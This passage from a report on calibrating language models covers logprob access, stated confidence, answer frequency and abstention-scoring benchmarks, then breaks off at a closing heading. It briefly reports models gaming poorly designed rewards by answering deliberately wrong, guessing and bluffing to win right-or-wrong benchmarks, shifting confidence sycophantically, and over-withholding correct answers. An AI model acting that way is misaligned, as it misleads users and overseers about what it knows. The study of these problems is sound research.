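Developers sell access to their models through an API, which lets other people's software send a prompt and receive the reply. Some APIs can also return "logprobs", the logarithms of the token probabilities. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove any request for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so outsiders apparently cannot get these models' probabilities.

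| Models | Token probabilities for outsiders |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because these models always reason |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently yes, but only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude models, through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible API | No |
| Models with published weights, such as Llama 3.1 | Yes, for anyone who can run them |

Anthropic offers an API that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this API ignores requests for log probabilities (logprobs) and always leaves that field of the reply empty. The document points programmers to Anthropic's own API for several other missing features, such as summaries of the model's reasoning, but not for probabilities.

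Even where OpenAI allows logprobs, they have not always worked. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users tested earlier models with reasoning switched off. One user tested four models and got the probability of the token each one wrote, but requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from its smaller version.

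An evaluator needs the probability of every answer letter, including those not chosen, to calculate the chosen letter's share of their total. Müller and colleagues found that using these shares instead of the raw probabilities improved calibration considerably. With the prompt they chose, models trained only to predict text put an average of 24% of their probability on the four letters, compared with 99% for models trained to follow instructions. The raw probability therefore partly measures how likely a model is to reply with a letter at all.

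The evidence for Google is older and may not apply to its current models. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reported that the API rejected requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Why the last token says little after long reasoning

Even if developers revealed token probabilities again, evaluators could not fully measure confidence the old way. On MMLU, GPT-3 had to choose a letter immediately after the question, so the probabilities of the four letters reflected its uncertainty. A reasoning model may first write several thousand tokens, ending with "therefore the answer should be C". It then gives C a probability of nearly 1 as its final answer, however doubtful the reasoning was.

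Write r for the text of the reasoning. The probability that the model ends up answering C is

P(C | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(C | question, r)

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning the model could write. An API that returned logprobs for the final letter would give only the last factor, for the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to write. Suppose that 60% of a model's attempts at a question reason their way to C and 40% to B, and that each attempt then gives its own conclusion 99%. The final letter's probability is 99% every time, although the model would answer C only about 60% of the time.

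In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but they reported the comparison only in an appendix because the written reasoning had biased the final token. They could not get any probabilities from OpenAI's o3, or usable ones from DeepSeek's models.

The effect varies between models. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one answer letter after reasoning. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models spread it more widely and were better calibrated. The researchers suspect that the cause is differences in training, which the developers have not disclosed.

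They also doubt that temperature scaling could fix the most extreme cases, because the remaining differences between the raw scores would be mostly noise, but they did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues had largely fixed the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models with a single temperature, but those models answered without long reasoning.

Token probabilities have another weakness in long answers. Claim-conditioned probability, one method that Müller and colleagues tested, gives each token a confidence and multiplies these confidences. A thousand tokens at 99% each give a product of about 0.00004, so the method rated long answers as almost certainly wrong whether or not they were correct.

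### Asking the model for a number

An evaluator who sees only the text of a model's reply can ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. A year later, Tian and colleagues showed in *Just Ask for Calibration* that chat models could do this when prompted, without extra training.

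The procedure used by Michael and colleagues for multiple-choice questions is typical:

1. Ask the model to reason briefly, choose an option, and give the probability that each option is correct.
2. Read the numbers from the reply, and rescale them if they do not add up to 1.
3. Take the highest as the model's confidence, and check that option against the correct answer.
4. Sort the answers into bins and compute ECE as usual.

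This takes one request per question and a few extra tokens. The researchers put about 7,500 questions to each of 11 models. Querying the nine models they accessed through commercial APIs cost about $565 in total.

They registered their plan of analysis in advance, which left less room to choose a flattering method afterwards. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and got 79% right. The gap depends heavily on the mix of questions, because the models tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The table shows results for three of the models on logic problems from a law-school entrance test (LSAT) and reading questions from a college entrance test (SAT).

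| Test | Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic | GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 0.50 |
| LSAT logic | o3 | 97% | 82% | 0.15 |
| LSAT logic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0.01 |
| SAT reading | GPT-4o | 93% | 79% | 0.15 |
| SAT reading | o3 | 98% | 76% | 0.22 |
| SAT reading | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 93% | 0.07 |

GPT-4o stated slightly more confidence on the logic problems than on the reading questions, although its accuracy on them was 57 points lower. The logic results come from 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers kept only those for which every model gave a scorable reply.

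Those tests differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model predicts the age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US actuarial tables give the true probability for whatever age the model predicts. The models' probabilities averaged 34.2% for being within 1 year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92.0%.

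Some models had probably memorized the tables, but the pattern remained in the replies that showed no sign of memorization, roughly half of the total.

The pattern is partly statistical. If confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, producing overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Michael and colleagues call this the simplest explanation for the same effect in people. A benchmark that reports one calibration figure could therefore make a model look overconfident or underconfident depending on how hard the questions are.

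A stated confidence is text the model generates, and it need not match the model's internal probabilities. In LifeEval, 91% of the confidences stated by models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities the researchers collected were multiples of 5%. Still, for GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probability. That comparison favours stated confidence, because the researchers took the token probabilities after the model had written out its reasoning.

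Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but a poorly designed reward can encourage wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a reward equal to the negative of the Brier score. On a question that a model has a 60% chance of getting right, an honest answer at 60% confidence receives −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence receives 0. Adding 1 point for a correct answer raises the honest answer's average reward to 0.36 and removes the incentive to be wrong. A benchmark that ranked models only on the Brier score of their stated confidence would also favor deliberately wrong answers.

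### Counting repeated answers

The other substitute measures confidence by how often the model gives the same answer, rather than by its statements about itself. The evaluator puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in generation, and groups the replies by answer. If seven of ten attempts at a sum give 76, two give 75 and one gives 74, the model's answer is 76 and its confidence is 70%. In the notation used above, this estimates P(76 | question), because each attempt generates new reasoning.

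Asking each question repeatedly multiplies the cost. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible API returns only one reply per request, so ten attempts at each of MMLU's 14,079 test questions would take 140,790 requests, and ten at each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would take 1,980. Each attempt is expensive with a reasoning model, so Müller and colleagues halved the number of replies they collected from one DeepSeek model on GPQA.

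With few attempts, chance also distorts the result. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of giving its usual answer to each question, and that answer is right on 70% of the questions. The model is perfectly calibrated, but in ten attempts the usual answer will often appear five or nine times. These chance differences alone produce an average ECE of about 0.11 with ten attempts and about 0.04 with 100. Evaluators can fairly compare two models this way only if they use the same number of attempts for both.

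Grouping matching answers is easy for letters and whole numbers and harder for anything else. For SciBench, a set of college science problems with physical units, Müller and colleagues used another language model to decide which answers matched. Two essays on the same subject may agree on some points but not others, so there may be no sensible way to count them.

Answer frequency measures consistency, not correctness. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in all ten attempts and get a confidence score of 100%.

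Even so, answer frequency did best in the comparison by Müller and colleagues. They took 250 questions from each of eight test sets and collected ten replies per prompt from 12 openly available models, 685,000 in all. Answers that a model gave more often were clearly more likely to be correct, on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. Stated confidence was not meaningfully related to correctness in any of the models without extended reasoning. It did somewhat better in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on the hardest science questions.

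They also asked the model whether its own answer was true and read the probability of "true", as Kadavath and colleagues had done. Several models gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1. The method also needs token probabilities, so an outsider could not use it on a closed model.

For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked models to judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, to stop them from favouring a particular letter. A model that rejected every option would get three of four judgments right, so these results do not transfer directly to the usual format, in which a model picks one option. The arithmetic questions do not have this problem.

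The two studies disagree about stated confidence. Michael and colleagues found that it had a strong positive relationship with accuracy. They tested mostly commercial models and pooled questions of very different difficulty. They also asked for the probabilities together with the answer, while Müller and colleagues asked afterwards in a separate prompt. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Michael and colleagues did not test answer frequency, so the evidence that it is more reliable than stated confidence comes from openly available models, none newer than August 2025.

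### How much missing access explains

Lack of access explains one specific loss, which is that outsiders cannot use HELM's method of computing ECE from token probabilities on GPT-6 Astra. The substitutes measure different things, so evaluators cannot compare results from them with HELM's older figures.

Customers' lack of access to probabilities does not explain why developers left calibration out of their own reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have their models' probabilities whether or not they share them, and they can also run a model a hundred times on the same question at cost.

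Hidden probabilities also don't explain why Hugging Face left calibration off its leaderboard of open models. Leaderboard hosts could have asked closed models to state their confidence in the requests they were already sending, as SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam later did. It was reasonable to be cautious about whether those figures meant anything, but hosts could have tested this by comparing them with the accuracy of the answers they were already marking.

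## Newer benchmarks that record confidence or penalise wrong answers

Since late 2024, several prominent benchmarks have again recorded something about a model's confidence. They use only the text of the reply, so they also work on closed models. Some ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage. Others let it decline to answer and deduct points for wrong answers, which tests a related but narrower skill than calibration.

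### SimpleQA's three grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. To be included, a question needed two people to reach the same answer independently and at least one of four OpenAI models to get it wrong. The researchers estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

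A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A hedged answer is graded like any other, so "I think it was Smith, but I'm not sure" is correct if it was Smith and incorrect if it was Jones. The table gives some results as percentages of all questions. The last column is the correct percentage minus the incorrect percentage.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
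|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 | −81.9 |

The F-score is SimpleQA's single-number summary. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers among all questions and correct answers among attempted ones. With c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted questions,

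F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues point out that a model gains from guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The threshold is actually lower, at about half the model's own F-score. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, would gain from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right.

They suggest closing this loophole by deducting a fixed number of points for each wrong answer. With a nine-point penalty, a model scores above zero only if it is right on more than 90% of the questions it attempts, and none of the models came close. The table's last column uses a one-point penalty, which puts Claude 3 Haiku ahead of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o gave more than seven times as many correct answers.

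Wei and colleagues also ran two calibration tests. In the first, they asked each model for its best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Every model's accuracy was well below its stated confidence, though the larger models did better than the smaller ones. In the second, they asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. The two were roughly equal for o1-preview, so it was close to calibrated on this test despite being overconfident on the first.

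They published these results as graphs, with no calibration score that could be listed on a leaderboard. *SimpleVQA* (2025), a set of 2,025 questions about images, also includes a graph of stated confidence.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration error beside accuracy in its main results table. The benchmark, known as HLE, has 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, grades the answer and extracts the confidence, and the evaluators use the grades and confidences to compute RMS calibration error.

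| Model at launch | RMS calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 73% | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 80% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 82% | 6.6% |
| o1 | 83% | 8.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 4.1% |
| Grok 2 | 87% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 2.7% |

When a model gets almost every answer wrong, its calibration error mostly reflects how confident it says it is. A model that is right 3% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 87 percentage points.

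The way the organizers chose the questions probably added to these errors. They tested each candidate question on models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and generally rejected it if the models could answer it. A perfectly calibrated model might give 80% confidence on 1,000 candidate questions and get 800 right. If the organizers kept only the 200 it got wrong, its accuracy on them would be zero and its calibration error would be 80%.

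Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Grok 2, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not used as filters and still had calibration errors between 73% and 87%. But different models tend to fail on the same questions, so the filter may have affected these three models' results too. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that calibration is a property of a model paired with a set of questions, so a result on one set does not guarantee a similar result on another.

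The judge, o3-mini, is instructed to enter 100% confidence when a reply gives none, so a bare "I don't know" would count as a wrong answer given with complete certainty. Adding "Confidence: 0%" to the same reply would make it count as perfectly calibrated.

Other papers use HLE's measure, though not always with the same bins. *AugMix* (2019), an earlier paper on image classifiers, sorted predictions by confidence and put 100 in each bin. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 proofs in theoretical computer science, follows HLE and uses its released code with a bin setting of 40. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* describes the measure with 20 bins of equal width.

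*GRACE* (2025) uses "calibration" in an unusual sense. It reveals a question's clues one at a time and compares the model's answers and confidence with the progress of human players. A model gets a perfect score only if it is always right, fully confident and ahead of the humans. A model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is calibrated in the usual sense but falls well short of a perfect score.

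### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame ordinary benchmarks for some of the hallucinations, or confident falsehoods, that language models produce. They consider a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

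Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. Model A declines the other 400, while model B guesses and gets 40 of them right. Model B has the higher accuracy, 64% to 60%, although it gave 360 wrong answers and model A gave none.

The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute. The claim that such tests keep models guessing is less certain, because it assumes that developers train and select models to do well on them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers some support, reporting that right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning often worsen calibration and increase wrong answers in other subjects. But those rewards are used in training, while a leaderboard affects a model only through its developer's choices.

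SimpleQA's results suggest that developers have some freedom in how often their models decline to answer. Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 1%, although Anthropic and OpenAI were competing on many of the same benchmarks.

To see how common the problem is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations from HELM Capabilities, the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the programming test SWE-bench, and HLE.

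| Evaluations | Main scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), HLE | Match with the reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Checks on whether the model followed instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Software tests pass or fail | None |
| WildBench | Rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour bluffing, because its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the criticism for eight of the ten benchmarks.

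The audit is small and covers the leaderboards that get the most attention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that HELM's wider collection includes tests that accept "I don't know". In one, a bias test, a model must answer questions such as which of two people planted a bomb, when the text contains no evidence against either.

They count HLE as a right-or-wrong test because accuracy is its primary metric. When they wrote, no reported accuracy had reached 30%, and most calibration errors were above 70%. They also object to using calibration error to measure hallucination, because a model that always reports 0% confidence would have no calibration error if all its answers were false and the worst possible error if they were all true.

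These objections are correct, but they show only that calibration error and hallucination are different. Users who read the first model's confidence would ignore its answers, but other users would be misled, so Kalai and colleagues would often prefer the model to withhold such answers.

### Announcing the cost of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

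p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t.

| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays when confidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | above 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 point | above 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 points | above 75% |
| 0.9 | 9 points | above 90% |

At a target of 0.75, a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. At 70% it expects to lose 0.2, so it should decline. (The 2025 paper prints a cost of 2 points for this target, but its own formula gives 3.)

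The American SAT once penalised wrong answers, as have some Indian entrance exams. The proposal differs from most earlier hallucination tests by telling the model the penalty and by changing the popular benchmarks themselves. Without a stated penalty, a developer cannot know how cautious the model should be. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the other benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

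An evaluator could then run the same questions at several confidence targets and check whether the model declines more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavior "behavioral calibration". It does not require the model to state a percentage, which can sound unnatural in conversation. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

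Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a similar idea on factual questions about obscure subjects. They told the model it would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering gives a higher expected score only above 70% confidence. They also asked the model to state its confidence and gave it a short list of principles, such as telling the truth. When the model declined a question, they made it guess, to find out whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini.

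| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 97% | 53% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% |
| Announced points, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% |
| Evaluator withholds the least confident answers | 56% | 32% |

The second row shows why the threshold matters. When the instruction didn't specify how uncertain was too uncertain, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, and a small Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions.

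Telling GPT-5 mini the points made its answering policy more moderate but did not make it calibrated. If it had answered only when it had a better than 70% chance of being right, it would have been right on more than 70% of the questions it answered, but it was right on 64%. An evaluator did slightly better with this model by collecting a stated confidence for every answer and choosing the cut-off afterwards. Zong and colleagues found that their own method targeted wrong answers better on average across three models.

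Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, agrees that leaderboards should stop giving zero for declining to answer, but calls this "necessary, not sufficient". He notes that developers have already made models somewhat more honest through training, without this change. He also wants benchmarks to publish abstention rates, ECE and the Brier score, because separate grades for right, wrong and declined answers would not show whether a model's confidence is accurate.

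### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built a penalty into a new test instead of an existing one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in areas such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. The main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

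The index adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for a declined or partly correct answer. Ignoring partly correct answers, if a model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points. This is positive only when p is above 50%, so the index matches a confidence target of 0.5.

The prompt, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, does not specify this threshold. A cautious model might reasonably take "only if confident" to mean at least 80% sure and decline a question on which it is 60% sure, giving up an expected 0.2 points.

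The table gives some launch results. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the rounded percentages in the paper.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | about 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of the 36 models, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index. Only three models scored above zero on the index. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program declining every question would have scored 0 and taken fourth place. The most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions.

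Artificial Analysis also publishes a general Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten tests, including HLE. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a measure of overall capability, which suggests it uses HLE's accuracy but not its calibration error.

### What abstention scores leave out

An abstention score checks only whether a model's confidence is on the correct side of one threshold, although Jackson and colleagues say that their benchmark measures "knowledge calibration". At a target of 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer, and both gain the same points if right and lose the same points if wrong. A reliability diagram would plot the two answers at different confidence levels and compare each level with how often the answers there were correct.

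The three models from the first section show how much can go unnoticed. Each would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. In the table, each model answers only when its confidence is above the target.

| Model | Points at t = 0.5 | Points at t = 0.75 | Points at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% confident | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Always 99% confident | 60 | 20 | −100 |
| 96% or 64% confident | 60 | 42 | 30 |

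At a threshold of 0.5, which AA-Omniscience uses, all three models answer every question and tie. At 0.75, the model with two levels of confidence moves ahead because it declines the half of the questions it is less sure about. The 99% model's overconfidence does not lower its score until the threshold exceeds 0.8, when it keeps answering and the calibrated 80% model stops.

Testing many targets would recover most of what a single one misses. Multiply the points at each target by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. This doesn't change which model wins at any given target. A model with confidence q answers at every target below q, and averaging its points over all targets from 0 to 1 gives

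q − q²/2 if the answer is right, and −q²/2 if it is wrong.

Over a whole test, this average equals half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score. Combining enough abstention tests with these weights therefore gives a score that rewards both knowledge and honest confidence. The corrected reward that Tan and colleagues examined has the same form, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* also trains models on it.

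Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage takes one request per question and lets the evaluator apply any target later, whereas running the benchmark at ten targets takes ten times as many requests. This works only if the stated confidence matches whether the model would answer at each target. A model might report 60% and still answer when the instructions set a target of 90%, and only a test that allows it to decline would show this.

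## What developers reported about calibration from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 in March 2023, more than a year before SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam began prompting models for their confidence. Developers' reports have since grown to cover dozens of tests, and several give the share of a model's answers that are false, but calibration results have become rare.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

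OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU, one for the pre-trained model and one for the model after post-training, which included RLHF. OpenAI sorted the probabilities that each version gave to the options A, B, C and D into bins, then plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it.

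OpenAI reported this result in its section on the model's limitations. It called the model "highly calibrated" before post-training and wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly", but did not explain why in that section.

The bins include all four options for each question, whereas most of the ECE figures discussed so far cover only the chosen answer. Suppose a model always assigns a probability of 97% to its chosen letter and 1% to each of the other three, and is right 85% of the time. If the remaining correct answers are spread evenly, each of the other letters is correct 5% of the time. The gap is 12 points for the chosen letter and 4 points for each of the others, so ECE is 0.12 for the chosen answers alone but 0.06 over all four options. If OpenAI computed ECE from the bins in its plots, its figure of 0.074 could correspond to a gap about twice as large in the answers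 that users see.

Post-training barely changed GPT-4's average accuracy. In an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI compared the two versions on the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection. The average score was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after it. Some scores changed a lot, with a chemistry olympiad paper rising from 51.7% to 63.3% and the writing portion of the SAT falling from 90.9% to 84.1%, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI measured calibration on a subset of MMLU, not on these exams, but it is still unusually direct evidence that a model can lose calibration while its average accuracy stays about the same.

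OpenAI ran the traditional benchmarks on the version of GPT-4 without post-training, so the model's best-known score, 86.4% on MMLU, belongs to the well-calibrated version. A reader could also have matched that score to the wrong calibration plot, because customers received the post-trained version. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its reported results because parts of it had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data. BIG-bench was one of the two large suites that had measured calibration.

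Post-training improved other kinds of reliability. OpenAI reported large gains after RLHF on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular falsehoods. A developer can therefore have good reasons to accept some loss of calibration, as long as someone measures it.

These plots appeared soon after the first RLHF-trained assistants. OpenAI described InstructGPT, its first widely known model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, in early 2022. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported poor calibration after RLHF that summer, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. The equivalent delay for image classifiers was about five years, from AlexNet to the paper by Guo and colleagues. Language-model developers found the problem quickly, so ignorance does not explain their later silence about it.

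### Why reinforcement learning can leave a model overconfident

Training on text and training on rewards favor different probabilities. Suppose a model meets many questions that look alike to it, and answer A is right on 70% of them and B on the rest. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A. If its training minimizes log loss, the average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at q = 0.99. If its training instead gives 1 point for each right answer, the average reward is

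0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This keeps rising until q reaches 1, so reinforcement learning pushes the model from 70% towards certainty. Its preferred answer is A throughout, and that answer is still right 70% of the time. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the drift.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested this difference on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained it further in three ways on the same data, which covered seven benchmark tasks:

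- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers according to how they compare with the model's other attempts
- DPO, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones

Supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning made the model more accurate but left its AUROC roughly unchanged at 0.809. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank, but the researchers attribute this to the higher accuracy. A developer who reported only that gap could claim better calibration even though the model was no better at expressing its confidence.

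The experiment used one small model and trained it on the kinds of task it was tested on, so a large chatbot might not recover so easily. But it suggests that a loss of calibration like GPT-4's need not be permanent, and a developer would have to measure calibration to know whether the repair had worked.

### What outsiders measured on later models

Other researchers supplied some of the missing results. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plotted calibration on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam, using only the probability of the chosen answer. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time where its average confidence was 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. The researchers suggested that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models differed in more than size, and the plot did not compare GPT-4 before and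 after post-training.

GPT-4's good result in one band of confidence on medical questions is also consistent with the poor result OpenAI reported on MMLU. But a customer who had read only the medical paper would have trusted GPT-4's probabilities more than a customer who had read only OpenAI's report.

In 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* extended outside testing to models from Anthropic and Meta, covering Claude 1, Claude 2 and the largest Llama 2 chat model alongside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It cites GPT-4's system card, so OpenAI's disclosure had at least reached the specialists who could follow it up.

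Some of OpenAI's next models often assigned full confidence to their answers. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) studied how to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, which requires usable confidence scores from the cheap model. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini gave its answer a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. This tendency varied strongly between developers and was especially common in OpenAI's models.

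If nearly half of all answers have the same confidence, a user cannot tell from the probabilities which of them to check first. But complete certainty is harmless when the answers are right, so these shares are not calibration errors and do not show whether GPT-4o was worse calibrated than GPT-4. After the researchers fitted their own correction, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 0.048 on every benchmark they used. OpenAI could presumably have made a similar correction, or reported that customers needed one.

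### The nine reports reviewed in 2026

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the reports on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3, and found none. They name the GPT-4 report as the notable exception and say that later releases did not follow its example.

The selection covers most of the large developers, though thinly. Its only Meta model is Llama 3, from 2024, and it includes nothing from Google before 2025. Six of the nine models are open, so an outsider can compute their probabilities, as Müller and colleagues did for several open models. Customers of the other three, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, depend much more on what the developer chooses to publish.

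Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think that failing to measure calibration makes it worse as well as hiding the problem. They write, "Training optimizes what we measure, and we (generally) do not measure calibration." They point to several effects of post-training besides the one OpenAI plotted. A model that has learned to follow instructions is significantly more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented by the user. RLHF can also increase sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user.

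Poor calibration affects more than the people who read a model's answers. In a system that chains several models, confidence can determine whether the software acts, asks the user or stops, and one overconfident model passes its mistakes on to the next. Researchers also use language models to grade other models and to write training data. A miscalibrated grader can produce biased rankings, and confident errors in generated training data can carry over to the next model.

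The review's reporting proposals are more detailed than a new leaderboard column:

- Every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, using whatever definition of a correct answer the field already has.
- Authors should state which kind of confidence they measured, because a model's probabilities and its stated confidence can disagree.
- Researchers should agree on standard prompts and scoring for stated confidence, since that is what users see.
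- Work on essays and other free-form answers should continue in parallel, without delaying reports on simpler tasks.

The first proposal would cover most of the benchmarks in the nine reports. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that these benchmarks mainly use multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, whose answers an evaluator can mark right or wrong. The proposal is also compatible with the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues want.

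The review asks peer reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw, but this is hard to enforce for system cards, which developers publish themselves, usually on the day of a release, without needing a reviewer's approval. A calibration column on a leaderboard that developers care about would put more pressure on them, as would requests from large customers for calibration scores.

### Claude Opus 5 and the measures that replaced calibration

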